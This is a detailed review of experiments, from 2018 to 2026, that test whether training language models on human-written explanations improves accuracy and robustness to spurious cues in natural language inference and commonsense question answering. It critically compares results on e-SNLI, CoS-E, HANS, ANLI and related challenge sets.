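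The paper's main claim is that a separate predictor makes better use of the available data. If n pairs have both a label and an explanation, and a much larger number m have only a label, the separate predictor can train on all n + m. Jang and Lukasiewicz argue that the single model and the explain-first pipeline can use only the n pairs, because their training objective requires an explanation. In the 10% condition, this left the single model with about 55,000 training pairs, compared with 549,000 for the separate predictor. The single model's loss of 3.3 points is therefore at least partly due to discarding nine-tenths of the labels.

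Nothing about a single model requires this. Narang and colleagues designed WT5 to handle both kinds of example: if a pair has no explanation, the trainer leaves "explain" out of the input and uses the label alone as the target. They tested this with the 11-billion-weight model, keeping every label and cutting the number of explanations toward 100. Accuracy on e-SNLI stayed roughly constant. Jang and Lukasiewicz cite WT5 but train their single model without the label-only pairs, so their scarce-data columns understate what it can do. (The explain-first pipeline gets its missing labels back through generated explanations, which is why it does so well at 10%.)

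The WT5 result also suggests that the explanations contribute little to accuracy. If training on half a million of them improved the model's labeling, removing nearly all of them should have lowered validation accuracy.

This design does reduce the annotation needed, though. With a tenth of the explanations, the separate explainer's BLEU score on e-SNLI fell only from 29.36 to 27.83. Jang and Lukasiewicz have in mind languages with plenty of labelled pairs but few explanations. For those, either this design or WT5's mixed training would be a sensible choice.

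### Commonsense questions

Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced the second dataset, CoS-E, in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. They asked crowd workers to explain the answers in CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. In one example, the question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Version 1.0 has 7,610 training questions with three choices each, and version 1.11 has 9,741 with five, so both are much smaller than e-SNLI.

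These are the accuracies Jang and Lukasiewicz report on the development sets, of 950 and 1,221 questions:

| Design | v1.0, 30% | v1.0, 100% | v1.11, 30% | v1.11, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, label first | 61.19 | 64.11 | 50.10 | 53.43 |
| Explain first, human explanations | 54.95 | 55.96 | 43.68 | 46.93 |
| Explain first, generated explanations | 62.07 | 65.13 | 55.31 | 55.94 |
| Separate predictor (label-only training) | 65.05 | 65.05 | 57.74 | 57.74 |

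Here the single model, even when trained with all the explanations, scores below label-only training by 0.9 points on version 1.0 and 4.3 on version 1.11. Wiegreffe and colleagues found larger losses of 4.3 and 6.1 points. Both groups used T5-Base, but their label-only baselines on version 1.0 differ by about four points (69.16% and 65.05%), so training settings matter at least as much as explanations on data this small.

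Rajani and colleagues had reported the opposite, that explaining first raised accuracy on version 1.0 from 63.8% to 72.6%. But they used GPT to write the explanations and BERT to choose the answer, so some of the gain may come from world knowledge already in GPT. When they used human explanations in training and none at test time, BERT reached only 65.5%, a gain of about 16 questions out of 950. Jang and Lukasiewicz used T5-Base in both roles, trained the predictor on generated explanations, and got 65.13%, practically the same as with label-only training. Hase and colleagues, who also rebuilt this pipeline with two T5 networks, concluded that existing methods "struggle to learn from human explanations".

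Poor explanations in CoS-E may be partly responsible for the losses on that dataset. Narang and colleagues found a question about what to fill with ink to print where the answer was "printer" and the explanation was "health complications". Their raters judged that only 16% of a sample of CoS-E explanations supported the answer, compared with 78% for e-SNLI. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute the noise to version 1.11 and saw no such problem in version 1.0. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) left CoS-E out of their benchmark because they considered it too noisy, and instead used ECQA, a newer set of explanations for the same questions. The CoS-E losses are therefore weak evidence against explanations in general.

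### Do the label and the explanation belong together?

Jang and Lukasiewicz also tested how well a network can recover the correct label from an explanation alone. On e-SNLI, it recovered 97.90% of labels from human explanations, 89.94% from the separate explainer's, 89.74% from the single model's and 88.27% from the explain-first pipeline's. The gaps were much wider on CoS-E version 1.11, where the figures were 69.12%, 57.99%, 52.01% and 36.15%, in the same order. They took this test from Wiegreffe and colleagues, who had found the same ordering for the single model and the pipeline. Jang and Lukasiewicz present their results as a sign that predicting first gives more informative explanations.

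The scores mostly reflect label accuracy. If a model picks the wrong label, even a good explanation of that choice counts as a failure because it points to the wrong label. The separate explainer receives a correct label 90.81% of the time on e-SNLI and 57.74% on CoS-E version 1.11, and the test recovers the correct label from its explanations at almost exactly the same rates.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also examined whether a single model's label and explanation depend on the same things. In one test, they added random noise to the model's internal representation of the input words. Labels and explanations broke down at about the same noise level. This is weak evidence of a shared dependence, because enough noise breaks any output. For the hamburger question, the noisier outputs were fragments such as "a hamburger is a hamburger".

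Their other test is more informative. They used gradients to rank the input words by their effect on the label, masked the top 10%, 20% or 30%, retrained the model and measured the quality of its explanations. Quality fell more than when they masked random words. Likewise, masking the words that most affected the explanation reduced label accuracy more than masking random words did.

So the single model uses some of the same words to produce the label and the explanation, as it must if explanations are to influence labels. But those shared words could include the spurious cue, since human explanations often mention it. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient conditions for a faithful explanation.

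Neither group ran a challenge set or measured reliance on any particular cue. The single model and label-only training scored nearly the same on e-SNLI, which could mean that cue reliance fell or that it didn't change. A model that stopped using "nobody" as a cue would start getting some easy pairs wrong and some hard ones right, so its overall score might not change.

### What T5 had already learned

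Ross and colleagues avoided the default T5 models because these "have already been fine-tuned on the full SNLI training dataset". If so, T5 would have seen all the labels in advance, making Jang and Lukasiewicz's 10% condition meaningless.

The statement appears to be a mistake. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) list the labelled datasets they used for T5. The inference datasets are MNLI, QNLI, RTE and CB, not SNLI. Hugging Face's *Model Card for T5 Base* lists the same four. Ross and colleagues probably meant MNLI. Marasović and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Ross paper, write that T5 learned its NLI labels from MNLI.

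The underlying worry is still justified, because MNLI is the same task as e-SNLI, with the same three labels. T5 trained on MNLI inputs of the form "mnli premise: … hypothesis: …", with a single word as the target, and Jang and Lukasiewicz's predictor uses nearly the same format. Marasović and colleagues show that this head start is large. After fine-tuning on 48 e-SNLI examples, T5-Base labelled 79.2% of pairs correctly, while GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and up to 45 examples in its input, labelled 65.4% correctly.

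T5's earlier training on MNLI probably reduces the harm from having few labelled pairs, so the drop from 90.91% to 87.65% might have been larger for a network new to the task. It also leaves less to learn from explanations, and T5 may have picked up spurious cues from MNLI, including the word-overlap shortcut that HANS tests. The earlier training may slightly favour label-first designs, since it taught T5 to predict a label directly from a sentence pair. But it cannot be the main reason for the ranking, because the explain-first pipeline trained on human explanations falls even further behind on CommonsenseQA, which is not on the list of T5's training sets.

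## Adversarial and challenge sets: four smaller experiments, 2021 to 2023

The experiments of 2018 and 2021 mostly measured accuracy on ordinary test sets, where relying on a spurious cue doesn't lower a model's score. Between 2021 and 2023, four groups tested explanations or highlights on data designed to make models fail. Their results ranged from losses of accuracy to a 41-point gain on one part of HANS. The experiments differed in both design and test data, although people call all of the tests adversarial.

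### Three kinds of adversarial test

A challenge set such as HANS tests for reliance on a shortcut that its builders identified in advance. If a model fails where the shortcut gives the wrong answer and succeeds where it gives the right one, it is probably using the shortcut. The Hard part of the SNLI test set and the CAD pairs with edited premises similarly test for reliance on cues in the hypothesis.

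People wrote ANLI's items to fool particular models, using any trick that worked, so a model can score higher without changing how much it relies on spurious cues.

An automatic perturbation is a change a program makes to an existing test item that should not affect the label, such as misspelling words or inserting an irrelevant sentence. A model can fail this kind of test without having learned any spurious cue from its training data, because the new text may distract it.

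Only the first kind of test measures whether explanations reduce reliance on spurious cues, so good results on the other two do not establish that they do.

### Explanations that address the shortcut itself

Zhou and Tan (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, wrote explanations for HANS. A program builds the HANS sentences from 118 templates, so they could write one explanation template for each. In one pair, the premise is that the scientist was addressed by the psychotherapist, and the hypothesis is that the psychotherapist addressed the scientist. The explanation is that "addressed" is the active form of "was addressed by", so the two people swap places. In another pair, the premise only describes what happened if the psychologists ran, and the explanation ends "we do not know whether the psychologists ran."

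If explaining a label can stop a model from relying on word overlap, the effect should appear under these unusually favourable conditions. Every explanation here gives the grammatical reason why the hypothesis does or does not follow, in pairs where word overlap would suggest that it does. Explanations in e-SNLI, by contrast, may repeat a spurious cue and rarely mention why it is unreliable. The explanations here also contain no noise from careless crowd workers.

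Zhou and Tan trained on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 pairs per template, holding out a fifth of the templates at a time, so the largest training sets had about 1,500 pairs. They tested on seen and unseen templates, each with seen and unseen words. In their explain-first pipeline, a network built from BERT generated the explanation, and a separate BERT classifier then predicted the label from the premise, the hypothesis and that explanation. The baseline was the same classifier without explanations.

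With 16 pairs per template, the generated explanations scored above 90 BLEU on seen templates and words, and above 60 on unseen templates with seen words. Yet the classifier that received them was consistently less accurate than one trained only on labels, both in and out of distribution. Fine-tuning on e-SNLI beforehand helped with unseen templates and words, but the explanations still lowered accuracy.

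Accuracy rose sharply when Zhou and Tan gave the classifier the true explanations at test time. The classifier could evidently use a good explanation, so the problem lay in the generated ones. For pairs with unseen words, 99% of the explanations from the plain BERT generator mentioned a person or place that was not in the pair. After fine-tuning on e-SNLI, the figure was still around 60%. In one pair, the premise is that the chaplains near the singer needed the author, and the true explanation is that the chaplains near the singer are still the chaplains. The generator produced a sentence about psychologists, a musician, strategists, a writer and illustrators, ending with "we do not know".

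That last phrase appears only in explanations of non-entailment, so it reveals the label, much as the stock phrases in e-SNLI do. Zhou and Tan report that the generator never used it where the true explanation lacked it, and that its only mistake was to leave it out. The chaplain example and other sample outputs in the paper contradict this. In the chaplain example, the generator used the phrase although the hypothesis is entailed. BLEU is a poor measure of such errors because most of the words in a templated explanation are fixed. One wrong noun or a wrong final clause lowers the score only slightly but can reverse the label that the explanation supports.

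The study is good evidence against explaining first when training examples are scarce, because the classifier inherits the generator's mistakes. It is weaker evidence on whether explanations change what a classifier learns, because the explanation loss trains only the generator, which is a separate network. The baseline also learned from many HANS pairs in which all the words overlap but the label is non-entailment. Those labels alone teach a model not to trust overlap, an advantage the baseline would lack in ordinary training. Zhou and Tan did not test whether explanations help when the cue predicts the label throughout training and fails only afterwards.

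### Teaching a model which words to attend to

In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) used the e-SNLI explanations to train a model to give more weight to the words that people mention in them, without requiring it to write any text.

BERT processes its input in layers, each with twelve components called attention heads. For every token, a head computes weights over all the tokens in the input. These weights add up to one and determine how much information the token takes from each. The classifier predicts the label from a special token at the start of the input. Stacey and colleagues supervised that token's weights in the last layer, which determine which words feed most directly into the label.

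To turn an explanation into a target for the weights, they set eᵢ to 1 if token i belongs to a word that occurs in the explanation, and to 0 otherwise, ignoring common words such as "a" and "the". They then scaled the values to add up to one:

dᵢ = eᵢ / Σₖ eₖ

In the paper's example, the premise is "Wet brown dog swims towards camera", the hypothesis is "A dog is sleeping in his bed" and the explanation is "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims." Four tokens match: "dog" and "swims" in the premise, and "dog" and "sleeping" in the hypothesis. Each has a target weight of 0.25, and all other tokens have a target of zero. Training then minimises

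L = L_label + (λ / H) · Σₕ Σᵢ (aₕᵢ − dᵢ)²

where aₕᵢ is the weight that head h gives to token i, H is the number of supervised heads and λ sets the importance of the extra term (1.0 for BERT). A head that divides its attention equally among the four target words adds nothing to the loss. A head that puts all its attention on a full stop contributes 1² + 4 · 0.25² = 1.25 to the sum.

Supervising three attention heads worked better than supervising all twelve. The best results came from averaging the target built from the free-text explanation with a similar one built from the annotators' highlights, though the free-text target alone gave most of the benefit. At test time, the model receives only the premise and hypothesis and outputs only a label.

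This method acts on the label more directly than predict-then-explain does, because the extra loss changes weights that the classifier uses to choose the label. The table shows average accuracy over 25 random seeds after training on SNLI:

| Test set | Label-only training | Attention supervised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 | +0.40 |
| SNLI, Hard part | 79.36 | 80.15 | +0.79 |
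| MNLI, matched | 72.28 | 73.19 | +0.91 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 72.52 | 73.36 | +0.84 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | +1.59 |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.40 |

The number of seeds matters because runs that differ only in their random seed can differ considerably in robustness. Ross and colleagues trained over 700 models for this reason. In the most convincing control in any of the four studies, Stacey and colleagues shuffled the target weights among the words of each sentence. Accuracy fell to 89.50% on SNLI and 78.84% on the Hard part, below label-only training on both. The benefit therefore came from the particular words that people mentioned, not from the extra loss alone.

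The results support a small general improvement. Error rates fell by about 4% in relative terms on both the Hard part and the whole test set, so there is no sign that the method helped more where cues fail. The gain in percentage points was twice as large on the Hard part because the model made twice as many errors there to begin with. The gain on HANS is not statistically significant after a correction for the number of test sets, and the paper does not report separate scores for cases where the shortcut works and cases where it fails. On ANLI, both models did slightly worse than guessing. With DeBERTa, a stronger model than BERT, the gain on SNLI shrank to 0.10 points.

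The attention weights offer some support for reduced reliance on hypothesis cues. In the last layer, the premise received about 23% of the special token's attention without supervision, and about 51% when Stacey and colleagues supervised all twelve heads. A model that takes more information from the premise could stop relying on the hypothesis alone, but the weights do not show how the classifier uses that information. The dog example also shows that the model can learn to attend to "sleeping", one of the best-known contradiction cues in SNLI.

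For comparison, they rebuilt LIREx, an earlier system that does generate text. It writes an explanation for each possible label, then uses the explanations to choose a label. It has four networks and about four times as many weights as BERT. It gained 1.02 points on SNLI but lost 0.85 on MNLI and stayed level on the Hard part. Like the pipeline that Kumar and Talukdar rebuilt, it did relatively worse on data from another source.

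### Selecting highlights before predicting

Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, studied models that explain before predicting the label, but do so by highlighting parts of the input. One network, the selector, picks out sentences or words, and a second, the predictor, predicts the label from that text alone. If the selector leaves out a misleading sentence, that sentence cannot affect the predicted label. In most versions, the selector learns only from the task labels, by finding text that lets the predictor answer correctly.

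The tests used automatically altered inputs from five datasets: FEVER (checking claims against a passage), MultiRC and SQuAD (answering questions about a passage), and reviews of beers and hotels. Adding random words or a random Wikipedia sentence barely lowered any model's performance. The strong attack added a sentence that resembled the relevant text but had a different subject. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", it inserted "Jason Bourne was unmarried" into the passage. For a positive review of a beer's appearance, it inserted "The tea looks horrible."

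The table shows scores before and after this attack, for a standard BERT model that reads everything and for one of the two selection methods:

| Dataset | Reads the whole input | Selects, then predicts | Selector also trained on human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
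| Beer | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | – |
| Hotel | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | – |

Chen and colleagues compare how far scores fell under attack, and by that measure selecting first helped on every dataset except Hotel. But a model that starts with a lower score has less room to fall. The scores under attack were clearly higher with selection on FEVER and Beer, almost the same on MultiRC, and lower on SQuAD and Hotel.

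The Hotel failure apparently occurred because the selector had learned that "dirty" matters without learning to check what was dirty. The task is to judge a hotel's cleanliness, and the attack inserts sentences like "My car is dirty." The selector picked out the adjective 98.5% of the time when it was "dirty" or "clean", and 50% of the time when it was "old" or "new". With the beer reviews and sentences about tea, it picked out the adjective only 20.5% of the time. On Hotel, selecting first moved the reliance on single words from the predictor to the selector instead of removing it. The position of the attack sentence also mattered. On SQuAD, the score fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the sentence came last in the passage, and to 40.9 when it came first.

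Training the selector on human highlights increased the drop under attack on all three datasets that had them. The selector became better at finding the real evidence, but it also selected the attack sentence more often. On FEVER, with the attack at the start of the passage, it selected both in 77% of cases, compared with 34% without human highlights. Human highlights improved accuracy on clean inputs, but the attack removed that improvement, leaving the scores with and without highlights within about a point of each other (last two columns of the table).

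Chen and colleagues had more success with a method that takes much less work. They inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and trained the selector to leave them out. This raised the FEVER score under attack from 81.4 to 86.1 for the selector trained on human highlights. Highlights mark the evidence in passages that contain no planted distraction, so a selector trained only on them gets no practice at rejecting one.

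### Large gains on Adversarial NLI

Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023) report the biggest gains, in *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?* They trained their models on explanations, and "prompting" in the title refers only to the wording of the input, which begins "Is this true and why?" A typical target is "No it is neutral because the person is not necessarily training his horse." A single model gives the label first and then the explanation (predict-then-explain).

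Phrasing the task as a question is unlikely by itself to stop a model from relying on spurious cues. In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa in a similar format on 16 labelled MNLI examples per class, without explanations. The model scored 98.7% on the half of HANS where the shortcuts give the right answer and 7.4% on the half where they give the wrong one.

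For the 2023 paper, the researchers fine-tuned six models, with 60 million to 11 billion weights, on a third of the e-SNLI and ANLI training data. Some ANLI items come with explanations, and for the rest they used the label alone. Because the models trained on ANLI, its test sets are not out of distribution here. These are the accuracies for two of the models, T5 with 3 billion weights and BART-Large with 400 million:

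| Test set | T5-3B, labels only | T5-3B, with explanations | BART-Large, labels only | BART-Large, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 91.7 | 95.1 | 90.4 | 93.8 |
| SNLI, Hard part | 84.0 | 89.7 | 81.5 | 84.9 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 74.9 | 81.8 | 64.9 | 65.9 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 58.9 | 72.5 | 44.4 | 57.1 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 57.9 | 74.8 | 46.5 | 59.6 |
| CAD, edited premise | 69.6 | 83.0 | 66.1 | 77.3 |
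| HANS, word overlap | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.0 | 90.2 |
| HANS, subsequence | 46.3 | 30.3 | 27.3 | 63.7 |
| HANS, constituent | 38.6 | 17.1 | 22.4 | 63.8 |

The ANLI gains are the main result, but the gains on CAD pairs with edited premises are better evidence about reliance on cues, because the edit changes the label while the hypothesis and its cues stay the same. Results on HANS are mixed. Its last two rows cover the narrower shortcuts, in which the hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise or a complete phrase within it. BART-Large improved greatly on both, while T5-3B got considerably worse. Kavumba and colleagues do not explain this difference. T5-Small, the smallest model in the paper, scores exactly 0.0 on all three parts of HANS after training on explanations, which suggests that the HANS figures cover only the half of the dataset where the shortcuts fail.

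Gains this large are hard to reconcile with earlier work, in which explanations barely changed the accuracy of WT5 or T5-Base on e-SNLI. Here, T5-3B gained 3.4 points on e-SNLI with a third of the data.

The smallest model's results are even stranger. Trained on explanations, T5-Small, with 60 million weights, scored 52.5%, 56.4% and 59.1% on the three ANLI rounds. It did best on the third round, whose writers were trying to fool the strongest models, and almost matched the 11-billion-weight model there (59.9%). The paper does not explain this pattern, so its ANLI figures deserve caution until someone does.

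#### Do the controls show that cues became weaker?

Kavumba and colleagues give three weak pieces of evidence that training on explanations reduces reliance on spurious cues. They first compared how models scored with and without the premise. The model trained only on labels scored 87.2% with the full input and 63.7% with the hypothesis alone. The model trained on explanations scored 90.9% and 33.1%, the latter being chance. They conclude that this model had not learned to use cues.

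It is unclear whether the premise was removed during training or only at test time, and neither possibility supports the conclusion well. If the model was trained on hypotheses alone, it still had to produce the label first, and cues would still have helped it predict the correct label, so a score at chance would suggest that training had failed. If the premise was removed only at test time, the model may have responded to the incomplete input by giving the same label every time, which would also score about 33%.

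They also replaced the explanations with other text and measured accuracy on the e-SNLI validation set:

| Text after the label in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (label-only training) | 88.4% |
| Human explanation | 91.6% |
| Sentence from a book, similar to the input | 59.1% |
| Sentence from a book, unlike the input | 0.04% |
| Random words | 0.00% |
| Random characters | 21.00% |

If the new text had only removed a useful explanation, accuracy should have dropped to about 88%. A model that had learned nothing about the task would still get a third of the labels right by guessing. A score of zero means the model almost never wrote a correct label where the scorer expected one, so the odd targets seem to have broken its output. A fairer control would give each training example a real explanation written for another example, which keeps the style and length the same. The researchers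 avoided this because a borrowed explanation might happen to be valid for the new example.

Their remaining evidence is the pointwise mutual information between hypothesis words and labels, which Gururangan and colleagues had used to find the cues. The value for "frowning" and "contradiction" dropped from 0.1 to about zero when the targets included explanations. But this value is calculated from the training data, without a trained model. Adding an explanation after the label does not change how often "frowning" occurs in contradictions, so the value can drop only because the calculation also counts the words in the explanations. The drop therefore cannot show that a model relies less on "frowning".

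The best evidence that training on explanations reduces reliance on spurious cues is in the paper's appendix. The researchers fine-tuned T5-Small on 20,000 e-SNLI pairs, using five wordings of the question. Averaged over the wordings, training on explanations lowered accuracy on e-SNLI by about 2 points and raised it on CAD pairs with edited premises by about 22 points. This pattern is consistent with the model giving up a cue, since the cue helps on the ordinary test set and hurts on the edited one. The larger models improved on both sets, which could also happen if they had become better overall.

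### Explanations given only in the prompt

Putting explanations in the prompt differs from training on them, because the model only reads a few explained examples before the test item and its weights do not change. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gave five models eight examples each and tested them on eight adversarial datasets, which mix all three kinds of test, and two ordinary ones. Human explanations raised average accuracy for two models (from 62.4% to 66.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo) and lowered it for three. Explanations that ChatGPT wrote after seeing a few human ones raised it for all five, by 3 to 7 points. When the researchers swapped these explanations among the examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than with no explanations, so the content mattered. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl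 and colleagues, August 2026) compared sources of explanations on ordinary benchmarks, using four models and six examples per prompt. On e-SNLI, average accuracy was 72.4% without explanations and 72.6% with human ones. It fell to 70.1% with explanations from GPT-4o-mini and 60.8% with those from o3-mini, so the advantage of machine-written explanations in the 2023 study did not carry over to this setting.

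## Six models trained to give the label first, 2022

Ross and colleagues tested directly whether training on explanations makes a model rely less on spurious cues. They compared three families of models on two tasks, with training sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. With little data, explanations made some models slightly more accurate on items where those cues fail. With more data, most of these gains disappeared, and several models did worse than when trained on labels alone.

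### Models and training

The six models were BART-Base and BART-Large (140 and 400 million weights), GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large (345 and 774 million), and T5-Base and T5-Large (220 and 770 million). BART and T5 have an encoder that reads the whole input and a decoder that writes the output. GPT-2 has only a decoder, which continues the input text. The researchers used a version of T5 with extra training on plain text because they believed the default version had already been trained on SNLI.

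For NLI they used 1,000, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples from e-SNLI. They added commonsense questions because most earlier tests of robustness covered only NLI. For these they used 1,000, 5,000 or all 7,598 training questions from CommonsenseQA, with explanations from ECQA.

Each explanation run used two copies of every example, one with only the label as its target and one with the label followed by the explanation. In early trials this worked better than using the explained copy alone, and the researchers suspected that without the plain copies a model would fit the explanations too closely at the expense of the labels. The explanation runs therefore had 2n training rows, while the baseline had only n. With 64 rows per step and at most 50 passes through the data, a baseline with 1,000 examples could take about 800 training steps, and an explanation run about 1,600. Training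 could stop earlier if validation accuracy levelled off, so any advantage from the extra training may have been small. Training the baseline on two plain copies of each example would have removed that advantage.

The researchers ran each NLI experiment with five random seeds and each commonsense experiment with ten, because they had fewer robustness measures for commonsense questions and found it harder to separate real effects from noise. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) had shown in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* that one run is not enough, by fine-tuning BERT on MNLI 100 times. Accuracy on ordinary development data stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on the HANS items that swap subject and object ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

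### Why the label comes first

All the models wrote the label before the explanation. Ross and colleagues chose this order because of an experiment by Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* The experiment included a single network that explained first, which Jang and Lukasiewicz's comparison lacked. Schuff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on e-SNLI once in each order. The label-first model scored 89.70% on the test set and the explanation-first model 87.89%. On stress tests, which probe specific weaknesses such as difficulty with misspelled words and negation, they scored 59.28% and 52.74% respectively. The explanation-first model did better only on numerical reasoning, where both models got less than a third of the answers right.

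This is reasonable but limited support for predicting the label first. The paper reports five seeds only for its other systems, so the comparison between the two orders seems to rest on one run of each. The experiment also had no GPT-2 model trained on labels alone, so it does not show whether either order is better than training without explanations.

Because all six models were trained to give the label first, the 2022 results do not show whether explaining first reduces reliance on spurious cues. A 2023 experiment with planted cues examined that question.

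### Finding cues with a z-statistic

To find cues already present in the training data, the researchers used a test from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. That paper argues that in a language-understanding task, no single word should carry information about the label on its own, so every correlation between a word and a label is spurious. SNLI has three equally common labels, so each word should appear with each label a third of the time. The test measures how far a word departs from that:

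z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

n is the number of times the word appears, p̂ is the share of those appearances that have a given label, and p₀ is the base rate of one third. The denominator is the standard error of p̂ if the word and label are unrelated.

Suppose a word appears in 1,000 items and 600 of them are contradictions. The share is 0.6, which is 0.267 above the base rate, and the standard error is 0.0149, so z is about 17.9. If another word appears in 10 items and 6 are contradictions, the share is the same but z is 1.8, which could easily be chance. Pointwise mutual information, the measure Gururangan and colleagues used, gives both words the same score, so anyone using it has to decide separately which rare words to ignore.

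Ross and colleagues counted a word as a cue if its z was above 2 for some label. They left out words that appeared fewer than 10 or more than 200,000 times, and added a feature for whether at least 80% of the words in the hypothesis also occur in the premise. That feature had the highest score, 140.16 for entailment. The words "for" (93.86) and "to" (83.30) came next, both as cues for neutral, probably because adding a purpose is an easy way to write a caption that might be true. "Nobody" is a much more reliable sign of its label than "for", but it scored lower (68.44) because it is rarer.

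A word that appears 100,000 times passes this cutoff if just 33.6% of its appearances have the same label. Gardner and colleagues used a stricter cutoff, a z of about 5, to correct for the 28,000 words they tested. To check whether models pick up the cues, they gave a model a single word as its entire input. A model fine-tuned on SNLI gave entailment 14.7 points more probability, on average, for the 50 words most strongly tied to that label than for the 50 least strongly tied. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. As they acknowledge, one-word inputs are unnatural, and a model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

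A cutoff of 2 is a bigger problem for the commonsense questions. About one unrelated word in 44 will exceed it by chance. Only 43 words in CommonsenseQA exceeded it, and the highest score was 3.50, for "fountain". The paper does not give the number of words tested, but testing 1,900 unrelated words would produce about 43 by chance. Many of the commonsense "cues" may therefore be noise.

### Easy and hard subsets

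The researchers then used these cues to pick out easy test items, whose cues point only to the correct label, and hard ones, whose cues point only to wrong labels. They left items with both kinds of cue out of both groups. For example, a commonsense question counts as hard if "fountain" appears in a wrong answer, since the word is more common in right answers in the training data. HANS and CAD also change the type of text, and the researchers wanted a test that isolates reliance on cues. They reported accuracy on the hard subset and the gap in accuracy between the two subsets, and took a smaller gap as a sign of less reliance on cues.

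With thousands of cues, including words as common as "for" and "to", most sentence pairs contain conflicting cues, so only 76 easy and 333 hard items remained for NLI, about 4% of the SNLI test set. Each easy item changes accuracy on the easy subset by 1.3 percentage points. At 75% accuracy, the standard error on the hard subset is about 2.4 points, though this matters less when comparing two models on the same items.

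Reliance on cues probably explains only part of the gap. When BART-Base trained on labels alone, its gap shrank from 25.4 points with 1,000 examples to 8.8 with 100,000, even though more data gives a model more chances to learn a cue. For example, a random sample of 1,000 SNLI pairs would contain "nobody is" only about three times. Some of the hard items are presumably difficult for other reasons, and a better model gets more of them right.

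There were three other robustness measures for NLI: HANS, CAD, and Gururangan and colleagues' Hard part of the SNLI test set. (The hard subset is a different and much smaller selection.)

### The effect of training-set size

The table shows accuracy on the hard subset after label-only training, followed by the change from adding explanations. A dash means the change was too small for the paper to print.

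| Model | 1,000 examples | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Base | 56.9 (+1.4) | 71.1 (−4.5) | 76.9 (−2.3) | 80.7 (−2.8) |
| BART-Large | 73.8 (+2.0) | 82.3 (–) | 86.4 (–) | 88.0 (–) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 47.6 (+3.6) | 65.1 (+1.3) | 73.2 (−1.4) | 76.5 (–) |
| GPT-2 Large | 50.5 (+3.6) | 68.2 (–) | 76.9 (−2.0) | 79.3 (–) |
| T5-Base | 67.4 (–) | 76.9 (−2.0) | 81.1 (−2.6) | 83.1 (−1.7) |
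| T5-Large | 75.4 (–) | 82.2 (–) | 85.1 (–) | 87.0 (–) |

With 1,000 examples, both BART models and both GPT-2 models gained accuracy. With 50,000, four of the six models lost accuracy and none had a gain large enough to report.

The gains are also small compared with those from more labels. Going from 1,000 to 2,500 labelled pairs, without explanations, raised accuracy on the hard subset by 3.5 points for BART-Large, 4.4 for BART-Base, 7.7 for GPT-2 Medium and 8.7 for GPT-2 Large, in each case more than the model gained from 1,000 explanations. Someone with a fixed annotation budget would probably do better to buy labels, unless the explanations are useful for another reason.

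Other measures fit the pattern less well. GPT-2 Large gained on HANS at every training-set size, from 2.1 points with 1,000 examples to 3.4 with 100,000. BART-Large gained 2.4 points on HANS with 100,000 examples, and it gained on CAD at five of the six sizes. T5-Base lost 4.6 points on HANS with 1,000 examples, so even with little data the benefit did not extend to every model.

The reason the benefit fades with more data is not settled. Explanations may add useful information when the model has only 1,000 labels, whereas 100,000 labels may already supply most of that information. Learning to write explanations would then take up capacity that the model could use for choosing labels. This would also fit the paper's finding that the larger model in a family tends to gain more, or lose less, from explanations. BART-Large avoided BART-Base's losses, and T5-Large lost less than T5-Base. The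 evidence from GPT-2 is weaker, since on the hard subset the larger model gained no more than the smaller one at 1,000 examples and lost slightly more at 50,000. With only two models per family, this is a tendency at best. Size has no visible effect across families, as GPT-2 Medium gained where the much larger T5-Large did not.

Ross and colleagues speculate that T5 differs because of its earlier training. BART had learned only to restore damaged text and GPT-2 only to continue text, while this version of T5 had learned to do both. The researchers do not know why learning both would matter.

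### BART-Large with 1,000 examples

The paper gives its fullest results for runs with 1,000 examples. The next table shows these results for BART-Large, with standard errors over the five seeds in brackets. The last column is a control in which each example had an explanation written for a different example.

| Measure | Labels only | Own explanations | Reassigned explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
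| SNLI test set | 84.62 | +1.05 (0.21) | −0.59 (0.37) |
| CAD | 71.20 | +1.75 (0.34) | −2.11 (0.45) |
| HANS | 50.18 | +0.44 (0.19) | +0.86 (0.52) |
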